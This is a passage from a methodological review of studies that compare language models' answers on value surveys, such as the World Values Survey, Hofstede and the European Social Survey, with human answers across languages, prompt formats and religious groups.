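The narrower meaning lowers the answer by 1.0, and the language itself lowers it by another 1.5. To test whether weak comprehension explains the 1.5-point drop, researchers could add control questions with known answers, such as which number someone who thinks casual sex is always wrong would choose. If the model does equally well on these in both languages, weak comprehension is unlikely to explain the drop.

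Researchers could test whether a model associates a language with its speakers' values by varying language and nationality separately, asking in Arabic for a Dutch person's answer and in Dutch for an Egyptian's. If the model treats the language as a clue to who is asking or answering, stating the nationality should remove most of the language's effect. The remaining difference should also resemble the real difference between the populations, which can be checked where survey data exist.

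The design needs at least two independent translations per language and several English paraphrases, because rewording a question within one language can also change the answer. Paired versions of a benchmark, such as the Russian version of GYROval, could supply some of the material. Existing studies cover only parts of this design.

### Language compared with stated nationality

*LLMs and Cultural Values* varied both language and nationality but did not test every combination. Between November 2024 and April 2025, it put 24 items from Hofstede's module and 39 from the World Values Survey to ten models in eleven languages. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen. The researchers used official translations where they existed and machine translations corrected by native speakers for the rest.

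Each language represented one country, such as Arabic for Egypt and Persian for Iran. The models answered in the local language, both "from the perspective of a human" and as a person of the given nationality, and in English as a person of that nationality. Each combination was run twelve times. The table gives average correlations with human data.

| | Local language | Local language and nationality | English and nationality |
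|---|---|---|---|
| Countries compared on each Hofstede dimension | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Countries compared on each World Values Survey question | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Questions compared within each country | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, a high correlation means that a model's answers differ between countries in the same way people's answers do. Naming the nationality in an English prompt gave the best match, and switching to the local language made it worse. The last row shows how closely a country's pattern of answers over 23 questions resembles the model's pattern when the prompt targets that country. Here the language made little difference once the prompt named the nationality.

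The models' answers varied with the language of the question, even though the results for language alone were weak. On the World Values Survey questions, the standard deviation across countries averaged 16% of the mean with language alone, 18% with nationality in English, and 21% among people. On Hofstede's questions, language alone moved the answers more than nationality in English did (21% against 15%). Changing the language therefore shifts answers about as much as naming a nationality, but in directions that correspond less well to human differences. This suggests that much of the language effect comes from wording, competence or noise rather than from the speakers' values.

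It could also come from false beliefs about the speakers, but one example suggests otherwise. In Japan, 25% of respondents choose hard work as an important quality for children. Models chose it 51% of the time in Japanese, close to their average of 50% for all countries. When told to answer as a Japanese person, they chose it 72% of the time in Japanese and 73% in English. In this example, the stereotype seems to come from the nationality rather than the language.

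The question about the importance of religion was one of those on which models best reproduced human differences. Its answers run from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important).

| Country and language | People | Local language | Local language and nationality | English and nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Arabic | 1.03 | 1.89 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| Iran, Persian | 1.41 | 2.18 | 2.25 | 1.70 |
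| Turkey, Turkish | 1.52 | 2.72 | 1.87 | 1.69 |
| India, Hindi | 1.56 | 2.70 | 1.76 | 1.27 |
| United States, English | 2.30 | 2.79 | 2.34 | 2.28 |
| Netherlands, Dutch | 3.17 | 2.89 | 3.40 | 3.50 |
| China, Chinese | 3.25 | 3.43 | 3.32 | 3.29 |

When only the language of the prompt changed, the models on average rated religion as more important in Arabic than in Chinese, as people do, but the gap was 1.54 points instead of 2.22. In Turkish and Hindi they answered almost as they did in English, although Turks and Indians are much more religious than Americans by this measure. Unlike the average, DeepSeek-V3 rated religion as less important in Arabic (3.50) than in Chinese (3.00). The last two American figures come from the same prompt, so the 0.06 difference between them gives some idea of the noise.

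A match with the speakers' country also means little if the answers match other countries better. When questioned in Arabic without being assigned a nationality, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.26 with those of Egyptians and 0.69 with those of Germans. When they were asked in English to take an Arab perspective, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.39. In Dutch, their answers correlated at 0.84 with those of the Dutch, but also at 0.83 with those of Germans and 0.81 with those of Americans, so the Dutch match is weak evidence that the language brought out Dutch values. The study reports no significance tests, and with only eleven countries the correlations for single questions are rough.

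### Competence and consistency

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether models that know a language better also match its speakers' opinions better, as would be expected if weak competence were the main obstacle. It covered three Gemma models from Google and three OpenAI models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. The prompts asked a model to imagine how a group of random people would reply on a topic, without naming a country. GPT-3.5-turbo then labelled each reply as for or against. The researchers correlated the share in favour on each topic with the share in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, and used benchmark scores to measure competence.

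Among the Gemma models, higher competence was associated with a closer match in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, the relation was positive and significant only in English (regression coefficient 0.11). It was indistinguishable from zero in Danish and Portuguese and negative in Dutch (−0.19). Each family had only three models, so replacing one could change these slopes. GPT-3.5-turbo also translated the prompts, so the instrument depends partly on its competence in Danish or Dutch, although the researchers checked the translations.

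A model's self-consistency, meaning how closely its stances agreed when the same topics came up again, predicted the match better than competence did (a coefficient of 0.62). The models were less consistent than resampled human data, which reached 0.66 to 0.84. Part of this relation is probably just arithmetic, because noise lowers any correlation:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(model's consistency × survey's consistency)

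If a model's consistency is 0.25 and the survey's is 0.81, even a perfect underlying match would produce a correlation of only 0.45. The best observed matches were around 0.4. An unstable model may therefore look culturally distant when its answers are in fact mostly noise. If it is less stable in Danish than in English, it may look more distant from Danes for the same reason.

The same six models leaned differently depending on the language of the question. In Dutch, five matched Americans more closely than they matched the Dutch. In Danish, three matched Americans more closely than they matched Danes, and in Portuguese, none matched Americans more closely than they matched the Portuguese and Brazilians. These results don't support a general rule that models answer with the values of a language's speakers, or that they answer with American values in every language.

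### The same wording for people and model

One way to limit translation problems is to give the model the exact wording that survey respondents answered. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, using questions on whether acts such as tax cheating, abortion and political violence are justifiable. They asked each question ten times in every language the interviewers had used. For countries with several languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of interviews in each language. A phrase that is harsher in Arabic than in English should then affect both the respondents and the model, though perhaps not equally.

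The model's answers differed considerably between languages, but languages with similar answers did not clearly belong to the same families. As in most earlier comparisons, the match with people was closest in Western countries, but the results also depended on the subject:

- On cheating and bribery, the model condemned the acts almost everywhere, with little variation between countries.
- On personal and bioethical questions such as divorce and euthanasia, its answers clustered around values typical of Western countries.
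- On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

The direction of some shifts is unclear, because the paper interprets negative deviations as stricter judgments for personal morality but as more lenient ones for public order. The method also gives two countries the same score if all their interviews took place in the same language. Egypt and Jordan, for instance, would get identical scores in Arabic whatever their people think. Some of the lost diversity between countries therefore comes from using language as the only clue to nationality.

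### Values in conversations without a questionnaire

Anthropic's analysis, published in July 2026, used real conversations, so it had no survey items that translation could change. It covered three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations per model in each language. The researchers adjusted for task, topic and the values the user expressed. Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, through politeness, humour and affirmation. It leaned most toward rigour in English and Russian, where it more often corrected details or asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

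This analysis was not a survey and had no human comparison group, so it cannot show that Claude adopts the values of Hindi or Arabic speakers. Anthropic does not know whether the differences come from the amount of training text, its content or the conversational norms of each language. The four axes capture only 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments.

Labelling replaces translation as a possible source of bias. According to the technology site The Decoder, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and Anthropic tested for language bias but could not fully rule it out. If the model labels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, Hindi conversations will score higher on warmth even if Hindi speakers would find them neutral.

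### Differential item functioning across translations

A large set of models can serve as a sample for finding test items that change in translation, because models can answer every version of a test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used about 100 models in this way, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the numerical weights a model learns in training). The items test ability, not values, and each has a correct answer. They come from two benchmarks, one with 250 mathematical word problems in eleven languages and the other with 400 multiple-choice questions in seven languages, on subjects from medicine to the humanities.

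They fitted item response models separately in each language and compared the items' difficulty and discrimination, the counterparts of the intercept and the loading. They then looked for differential item functioning relative to English, where an item's difficulty changes by more than the general difference between the languages would explain. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages.

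| | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation of difficulty between languages | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Average rank correlation of discrimination | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |
| Tested items that function differently from English | 48.3% | 31.8% |

Item difficulty was moderately consistent across languages, and more consistent between European languages than between, say, French and Telugu. Discrimination was barely consistent, so an item that separated strong from weak models in English often failed to do so in other languages. Noise alone does not explain this, because estimates from separate halves of the sample of models agreed well within each language.

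On average, translation shifted the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 points for the items flagged as functioning differently. Swahili had the highest share of flagged multiple-choice items (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest share in mathematics (63%). The percentages in the table exclude the anchors. If all the anchors are invariant, the shares among all items fall to about 36% and 24%. But the researchers chose the anchors from the same answers, so a change that affected most items equally would look like a general difference between languages.

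The method removes differences in general competence but not in competence specific to one item. An item may have become harder in Swahili because the translation is ambiguous or because the models do not know a Swahili word in it. Swahili speakers would have to read the item to determine which explanation is right.

The results for discrimination are a reason for concern about value questionnaires, because metric invariance requires equal loadings. The difficulty of science questions was more stable across languages than that of other questions. Items about God, prayer or sexual morality depend more on culture than arithmetic does, so they may well be less stable across languages, but these benchmarks don't test that. Researchers could test it by giving a balanced set of religious items to the same models in several languages.

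## Wording, answer format and refusal

Even in a single language, researchers must decide how to introduce the questions, how to list the answers and what to do when a model declines to choose one. Survey interviewers follow a script, so human respondents in one country are mostly surveyed in the same way. Studies of language models differ on all three points, and these choices can change a model's apparent values.

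### Noise and signal on the Inglehart–Welzel map

Nguyen and Ahmad put the map's ten items to twelve models in English. Nine of the models had eight billion parameters or fewer, including three Chinese Qwen2.5 models and AceGPT-7B, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each item came with 30 different introductions, made from ten descriptions of the respondent (such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen") in each of three tones. The standard tone simply announced a survey question. The friendly tone invited honest thoughts, and the combative tone demanded a direct or frank answer. The researchers also ran one standard prompt ten times per item to measure random variation. For each model and item they calculated

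noise-to-signal ratio = (SD across repeats + SD across prompts) / SD between models

SD is the standard deviation, and the denominator uses the models' average answers to the item. For Mistral-7B on the importance of God, the ratio is (2.26 + 3.74) / 1.90 = 3.16. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in a single answer exceeds the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and item (42%), and refusals left it undefined in three more. The table shows five of the items.

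| Item | Median ratio | Highest ratio | Share of models above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities children should learn | 0.00 | 2.55 | 25% |
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 0.57 | 2.77 | 27% |
| Importance of God | 0.95 | 3.16 | 42% |
| National pride | 1.05 | 1.97 | 64% |
| Whether abortion is justifiable | 1.38 | 5.56 | 55% |

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 map units, comparable to the distances between countries, but never moved Qwen2.5-3B by more than 0.11. Missing answers may account for part of Mistral's shift. The model gave a usable answer to the God question for only 18 of the 30 prompts, and the SD of 3.74 on a ten-point scale means those answers fell near both ends.

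The 42% figure is probably somewhat high. Adding the two SDs overstates the noise if they are independent, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. For the small model Phi3-Mini on homosexuality, the sum gives a ratio of 1.35, but the square root of the summed squares gives 0.95. The ten descriptions may also differ slightly in meaning. "An average human being" suggests a typical opinion, while "an individual" allows an unusual one, so a model that answers them differently is not necessarily unstable.

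A more serious limit is that the "signal" is the spread between models, not between human cultures. Adding one model with unusual answers to the panel would lower every ratio without making any model steadier. A low ratio also doesn't mean that a model's answer can distinguish two countries. At a ratio of 0.5 on the God item, the noise is still about 0.95 points, three times the gap between the American and Slovak averages on a similar question. Conversely, models that agree closely with one another will have high ratios even if all of them answer steadily enough to be distinguished from Jordanians.

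Nguyen and Ahmad stress that their ratio tests reliability, not validity. Qwen2.5-3B gave a constant answer to seven of the ten items, which could reflect a settled position or a tendency to choose a particular number whatever the item says. The response bias that explains most of the variation between models on personality questionnaires would easily pass this reliability test.

### God, homosexuality and abortion

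In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B sometimes refused the survey's own question. With that wording, the God item was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. Restoring "How important is God in your life?" lowered the median to 0.95, and abortion became the noisiest item. They interpret this as unreliability moving from one item to another, but they asked each item separately, so rewording one could not have made another noisier. Abortion may have become the noisiest because the God item dropped below it. Still, the fall from 1.45 to 0.95 is a good reason to keep a survey's original wording.

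Libovický reworded items to avoid refusals, replacing "your life" with "human life" in questions about what is important. An atheist could sincerely answer that religion is very important in human life. The human respondents had answered about their own lives, so they and the model were answering different questions.

The homosexuality item looks fairly reliable, but GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B gave it a 10 whenever they answered, and answers at the top of a scale can mask the effect of a change in wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less steady, giving a different number from its first answer on 25 of the 29 later prompts. A low median across models can therefore hide an unstable model.

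### Refusals as missing data

Llama 3.1-8B gave no usable answer about homosexuality or abortion to any of the 30 prompts. AceGPT-7B gave none about national pride and answered the God question for only four prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad call the complete refusals categorical, but these refusals occurred at temperature zero. With random sampling, AceGPT gave a number for national pride in five of ten attempts, and Llama gave one for homosexuality in three of ten.

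Researchers who leave out refused items assume that the remaining items would give the same result. An invented example shows how this fails. Respondents in countries A and B rate how justifiable homosexuality and tax cheating are on a scale from 1 to 10. Country A averages 2 on both questions, while country B averages 9 on homosexuality and 3 on tax cheating. A model would answer 9 and 2, but it refuses the question on homosexuality. Over both questions, its average distance would be 3.5 points from country A and 0.5 from country B. On tax cheating alone, the distances are 0 and 1, so the model wrongly appears closer to country A.

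| Treatment of the refused item | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|
| True answer, 9 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Item dropped | 0 | 1 |
| Coded as the midpoint, 5.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Coded as 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Coded as 10 | 4 | 1 |

The model is much closer to B, but dropping the item makes it look identical to A. Coding the refusal as a midpoint also puts the model closer to A, because 5.5 is equally far from both countries and only the tax question then separates them. Midpoint coding also makes a model that always refuses look perfectly consistent. The last two rows show that the observed answers alone are not enough to determine which country is closer.

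Refusals often fall on the questions that best separate cultures. *CIVICS* (2024) counted 351 refusals from five models asked about socially sensitive statements, and examined the differences on LGBTQI rights and immigration in particular. Refusal rates also depend on the instructions. In *My Answer is C* (2024), the older Llama2-7b-Chat refused up to 51.4% of the time on survey questions, and models generally refused less when the prompt was stricter about requiring an answer. A stricter prompt can therefore change both which items are compared and how models answer them.

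People also skip questions, though less often. Wightman and colleagues excluded from their main analysis every item that at least one model refused completely. These included the two items that European respondents skipped most: their position on a left–right scale (14.9%) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%). Excluding an item for everyone ensures that models and people are compared on the same items, but it also shifts the comparison toward less contested subjects.

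Nguyen and Ahmad left both models that refused to answer off their map. As an illustration only, they scored AceGPT's national pride at the midpoint of the scale, which placed it nearest to East Asian and Eastern European countries. They note that even this score does not bring the Arabic-trained model close to Arab values. This is weak evidence against an effect of Arabic training, because if most people in Arab countries are very proud of their nationality, the midpoint score itself moves the model away from them.

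### Option order, labels and answer words

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared several ways of changing a prompt without changing its meaning. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three sets of opinion questions, one of them from the World Values Survey, and three sets of questions with correct answers. For each item they measured

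consistency = number of variants that got the most common answer / number of valid variants

| What changed | Opinion questions | Questions with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.328 | 0.485 |
| Layout | 0.743 | 0.873 |
| Labels, such as numbers for letters | 0.771 | 0.827 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.888 | 0.938 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.933 | 0.938 |

A model that always picked the first of four options would score 0.25 if each option came first equally often, so the models, which scored 0.328, seem to have followed position more than content. But that score may be too low. Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched substituted labels to the original options, but not how they matched reordered opinion options. If they compared letters without mapping them back to the original options, a model that kept choosing the same opinion would have counted as changing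 its answer.

Other evidence confirms that answer order matters, at least in small models. When Williams and colleagues reversed the answer scale for Phi-3, its average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the team used each order for half of the samples.

Yes-or-no questions raise another problem, because a model may say yes both when asked whether it approves of an act and when asked whether it opposes it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on twenty moral dilemmas, including some about assisted dying. Let p₁ be the probability that a model endorses an act when endorsing it means saying yes, and p₂ the probability when endorsing it means saying no. Then

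stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

bias = p₁ − p₂

Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" 90% of the time and to "Do you oppose?" 70% of the time, so p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.3. Its stance is slightly favourable, at 0.2, but its bias toward yes is 0.6. Asking only the first question would make it look strongly in favour.

Huang also varied the order and labels of the answers to separate the causes of this bias. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, where −1 is the extreme. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 and the position of the options for the rest. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias on the same test (−0.08), but when neutral labels such as A and B replaced yes and no, it had a bias of 0.42 towards the option that expressed an affirmative verdict. Newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones. Biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided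 and disappeared where it firmly favoured one side, so a set of easy questions can hide a model's bias.

### Free text and reasoning before the answer

Huang also had the models state their decisions on the same dilemmas in free text, which other models then classified. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the replies, and the median correlation between the resulting stances and numerical ratings of the same acts was 0.87. This seems to conflict with the rank correlation of 0.04 between questionnaires and free text that Didenko and colleagues cite. The results probably differ because Huang asked for a decision on the same dilemma in both formats, while the other test compared general statements about values with responses to particular situations. If so, changing the format may reduce agreement less than changing the question does.

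Asking for reasoning before the answer has less predictable effects. Libovický tested four small models with and without reasoning and compared their answers with American averages. The models gave either their most probable text or randomly sampled text. The table gives the mean squared difference between the models' answers and the American averages. For comparison, the mean squared difference between pairs of countries in the study ranges from 0.009 to 0.069.

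| | Direct, most probable | Direct, sampled | Reasoning, most probable | Reasoning, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

With reasoning, Mistral's single answers put it farther from Americans than any two countries were from each other. Changing only the sampling, so that answers were averaged over many runs, brought it about as close to Americans as one Western country is to another. Some of the improvement from sampling is arithmetic, because an average can fall between two answer options, as national averages do, while a single answer can't. Reasoning with sampling brought three of the models closer to Americans but moved EuroLLM farther away.

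Larger models also differ in how much reasoning changes their scores. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched six of them from minimal to high reasoning effort, average scores shifted by 0.37 standard deviations for GPT-5.4 and 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with about 0.09 from resampling alone. Scores for the other four shifted by 0.17 or less. A request for reasoning may not produce any. In Huang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning on 96.5% of calls at low effort.

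### Stability, extrapolation and steering

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind claims about a model's culture. It used five leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

A result is stable if harmless changes of format don't alter it. The researchers asked the models 180 opinion questions, listing the options in ascending or descending order and requesting either a number or the full text of an answer. For example, 1 meant "very important" in one version of "How important is religion in your life?" and "not at all important" in the other. The resulting shifts often exceeded the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a less direct test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters written to express opposite cultural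 values. Asking the models for reasons significantly changed their ratings on three of Hofstede's six dimensions.

Extrapolation means inferring a model's position on some cultural dimensions from its position on others. The researchers grouped 65 countries by all six Hofstede dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions produced the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, agreement with the original groups was close to chance, both in human data and when the models answered as people from those countries. A model that resembles Swedes on individualism may therefore not resemble them on other dimensions, though this limit also applies to comparisons between human cultures.

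In a test of steering, models were told to answer as typical people from 15 countries. Their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as countries were from one another. A prompt optimised on human examples reduced this ratio to 1.94. Country scores lie close together because each summarises many people, whereas the model had to choose one option per question. An individual Turk's answers would probably also lie farther from the Turkish average than a neighbouring country's average does. The ratios therefore do not quite show that people from another country are a better guide than the model.

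Khan and colleagues also showed that adding a neutral option can change the result. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier concluded that GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality. Given four options and no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others, but it chose "No preference" every time when that was added as a fifth option. The four-point scale may have made tiny leanings look like preferences, but the midpoint could also be a safe answer that hides a real leaning. Khan and colleagues do not regard cultural evaluations as fundamentally invalid. They recommend registering the method in advance and deliberately looking for formats that overturn the result.

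### When a framing effect breaks invariance

A framing effect does not spoil every comparison. If two respondents share the same loading and intercept apart from the effect of the format, then

difference in answers = loading × difference in trait + (effect on one − effect on the other)

If a combative tone raises every model's answer by one point, the differences between the models stay the same and the item can still be invariant across them. But such effects usually differ between models. The change of tone that moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units hardly moved Qwen2.5-3B, and Kamal and colleagues found that models differ significantly in which prompt changes affect them. Huang found that Google's models leaned toward the first option on yes-or-no questions, while the Claude models with a sizeable position bias leaned toward the last.

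Comparing models with people is harder than comparing them with each other, because the human respondents never saw the combative prompt. A shift shared by all the models doesn't change their ranking, but it may change which country they are closest to. People also show order effects, but Williams and colleagues describe these as generally modest, so most of a model's shift would remain in the comparison.

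A shift shared by two personas leaves the gap between their answers unchanged only if both answers have room to move on the scale. Suppose a model answers the God question with 10, the maximum, as a devout person and 4 as a secular one. A format that raises answers by one point leaves the devout answer at 10 and moves the secular one to 5, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 5.

Where effects do differ, averaging over varied prompts removes part of the problem. With P prompts, each repeated R times, the error in a model's average answer has

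variance = variance across prompts / P + variance across repeats / (P × R)

For Gemma2-2B on the God item, the standard deviations were 1.52 across prompts and 1.62 across repeats. Running one prompt 30 times leaves an error of about 1.55 points, while running 30 prompts once each leaves about 0.41. Using many prompts works only if they vary in ways that affect the answers. Thirty combative prompts would all share the effect of that tone, and any preference for the first option would affect all thirty prompts if they listed the options in the same order.

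Some recent models also answer more consistently than the small ones that make up most of these studies. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave nearly the same answers over ten runs, with a reliability of 0.97 or higher on both questions, though GPT-5.4-mini reached only 0.60 on one of them. All ten runs used the same prompt, however, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the model that kept changing its answer about homosexuality when the wording changed.

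Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found more stable scores on an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Each of the eight models scored much the same when it repeated the questionnaire, and telling the models that they were philosophers changed none of the four scores. Averaging over several items probably helps, because it reduces the effect of random variation in any one answer.

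Didenko and colleagues found that their models' ranking stayed stable across topics, roles, two languages and two temperatures, even though scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. But they kept the two options of each item in a fixed order, after a small pilot had found no substantial order effect. The answer that counted toward the score came second in 129 of the 141 items whose options they could classify. A model that tended to choose whichever option came second would therefore have scored higher under every condition, which would have made its rank look stable.

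## Comparing models with religious groups

Most studies that compare models with people group the people by country. Wightman and colleagues also grouped them by religion. In August 2026, they compared ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, who had answered the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. Each model answered every question 20 times in English, and the researchers used its most common answer. They kept the 45 questions that every model had answered at least once. For each person, model and question, they calculated

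alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

If a person answers 2 on a six-point question and the model answers 5, the alignment is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. A person's score for each model is their average alignment over the questions, and a religious group's score is the average over its members.

Across all respondents, the models' average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. Muslims scored 0.035 below these averages on average, the largest shortfall of any social group. Orthodox Christians were also near the bottom, while Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims. More religious people scored lower than less religious people. These differences are small, since 0.035 on a six-point question is about a fifth of a scale point.

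Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and homosexuality may explain much of the religious gap, because most models either refused to answer them or answered in favour of equal rights. A total score can't show whether this is true, because it combines these questions with all the others. A Muslim and a Protestant could match a model equally well on the importance of helping others and differ only in how well they match it on adoption by gay couples.

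### What religion adds to country

Country alone accounted for 7.3% of the differences between individuals' scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. Fifteen social characteristics, including denomination, religiosity, income, education and age, together accounted for no more than country did. Country and these characteristics combined accounted for between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7). On the 21 items from Schwartz's questionnaire, country mattered much less for most models.

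These figures don't measure what religion adds once other characteristics are controlled for. The researchers made predictions from country, from all fifteen characteristics and from both, but not from the characteristics with religion left out. The gap between Muslims and Protestants is a simple difference in averages, so it may partly reflect income. People who found it hardest to live on their household income scored 0.0385 lower than those who lived most comfortably, a slightly larger gap than the one between Muslims and Protestants.

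The gap may also partly reflect differences between countries. Swedes had the highest average score and Bulgarians the lowest, a difference of 0.090. Many of Europe's Protestants live in the Nordic countries, while Orthodox Christians are concentrated in countries such as Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece. Wightman and colleagues tried to match each country's social composition to that of the whole sample by reweighting respondents, but the country averages remained almost as far apart. They conclude that social composition does not explain the differences between countries. This conclusion is weakest for religion, because denomination remained noticeably unbalanced after the reweighting. Reweighting cannot make a Swedish sample resemble a Greek one if the Swedish sample contains hardly any Orthodox Christians.

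### The invariance this comparison needs

The claim that the models' answers were closer to Protestants' answers than to Muslims' does not require invariance. Wightman and colleagues also conclude that models represent some groups' values better than others'. Because their score compares raw answers one question at a time, this conclusion requires every question to have the same loading and intercept across the religious groups and the models.

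The comparison also requires equal error variances, because the score falls when a group's answers are more scattered. Suppose a model answers 4 on a six-point question. If everyone in one group answers 4, that group scores 1. If half of another group answers 3 and half answers 5, its average is also 4, but it scores 0.83. This 0.17 difference is almost five times the shortfall for Muslims.

The researchers did not test invariance. They cite two earlier studies as evidence that the concepts are stable enough across the countries they compare. The 2008 study of the survey's 21 value items compared countries rather than religions and found only metric invariance. The other study, by Alemán and Woods, supports comparisons only among a few post-industrial democracies, and Ukraine and Montenegro hardly fit that description.

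*A Threat to the Occident?* (Czymara and Eisentraut, 2020) provides a closer test, using eleven of the 21 value items and pooling the survey's first eight rounds. It compares Muslim immigrants (including immigrants' children) with Christian and non-religious natives in each of four countries. The table shows how much CFI fell at each step. The last two columns both give the fall from the model with equal loadings.

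| | Equal loadings | Equal intercepts on all items | Equal intercepts except on tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.005 |
| France | 0.001 | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Germany | 0.000 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| Sweden | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.005 |

Full scalar invariance failed everywhere because of one item, which describes a person who follows the customs handed down by their religion or family. When Czymara and Eisentraut estimated separate parameters on that item for non-religious people, the other items passed. They find the failure unsurprising, since the item mentions religion. Wightman and colleagues also put this item to models, so a model's match with non-religious people depends partly on a question that works differently for that group.

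This is fairly good evidence that researchers can compare the values of Christians and Muslims in these four countries, but Muslims made up only 2% to 5% of each country's sample. Because large groups dominate the fit indices, even a clear bias in the Muslims' answers might hardly have lowered CFI. The test also leaves out the questions on trust, climate change, gender equality and homosexuality, which make up much of the comparison with models.

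Response styles could also produce differences between religious groups. A model that favours the middle of the scale will match people who do the same more closely. To check this, Wightman and colleagues scored an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint, and found that it matched some groups better than others. In their view, a preference for the midpoint does not explain the main results, but it may explain part of some groups' scores, especially with models such as Mistral Large that often give middle answers.

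### Groups too small to compare

Wightman and colleagues do not report how many respondents belonged to each denomination, but earlier rounds of the survey give a rough idea. Czymara and Eisentraut pooled eight rounds and had only 268 Muslim immigrants in Sweden (about 34 per round) and 426 in France (about 53 per round). A single round therefore can't support a claim about Swedish or French Muslims. Pooling all 30 countries probably provides enough Muslims for an average, but it combines Bulgarian Turks, French people of North African descent and Israeli Arabs.

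The European data support even fewer conclusions about other religions. The survey puts all Eastern religions in one category, so it cannot separate Hindus from Buddhists, and few Europeans belong to either religion. Most of the Jewish respondents probably live in Israel, where 906 people took part in total, so it would be hard to tell whether a result for Jews reflected their religion or their country.

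### Why a country is a poor stand-in for a religion

Researchers who want larger samples often use the averages of mostly Muslim or mostly Hindu countries instead of averages for Muslims or Hindus themselves. But a country's average may not be close to the average of any religious group in it. Suppose 60% of a population belong to a religion whose members rate the importance of God at 9 on average, and 40% belong to one whose members rate it at 6. The national average is 7.8, so a model that answers 8 is only 0.2 points from the country's average but 1 point from the first group's and 2 points from the second's.

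Another problem is that nationality seems to affect people's answers more than religion does. *Nations Versus Religions* (2014) compared 121 religious groups within 56 countries on 16 questions about personal values and values for children, and found that nations had a much stronger influence than global religions. Minkov's *Do religions account for important cultural differences?* compared 100 religious groups in 27 African countries. Almost all clustered with other groups from the same country, and no cluster consisted of people of one religion from different countries.

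White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, found a clearer effect of religion. They measured cultural distances between religious groups using World Values Survey answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries. People who shared a religious tradition and level of commitment were more alike, within and across countries, than people who did not. This held when they left out overtly religious values, though nationality was still the stronger predictor. According to LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*, Christians, Jews and Buddhists were fairly close to non-religious people on many dimensions, while Hindus and Druze were far from them.

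These studies disagree about whether religion has a modest effect or almost none, but both results are reasons not to use a country to represent a religion. If nationality is the stronger influence, a model's distance from Jordanians may be a poor guide to its distance from Indonesian or Nigerian Muslims.

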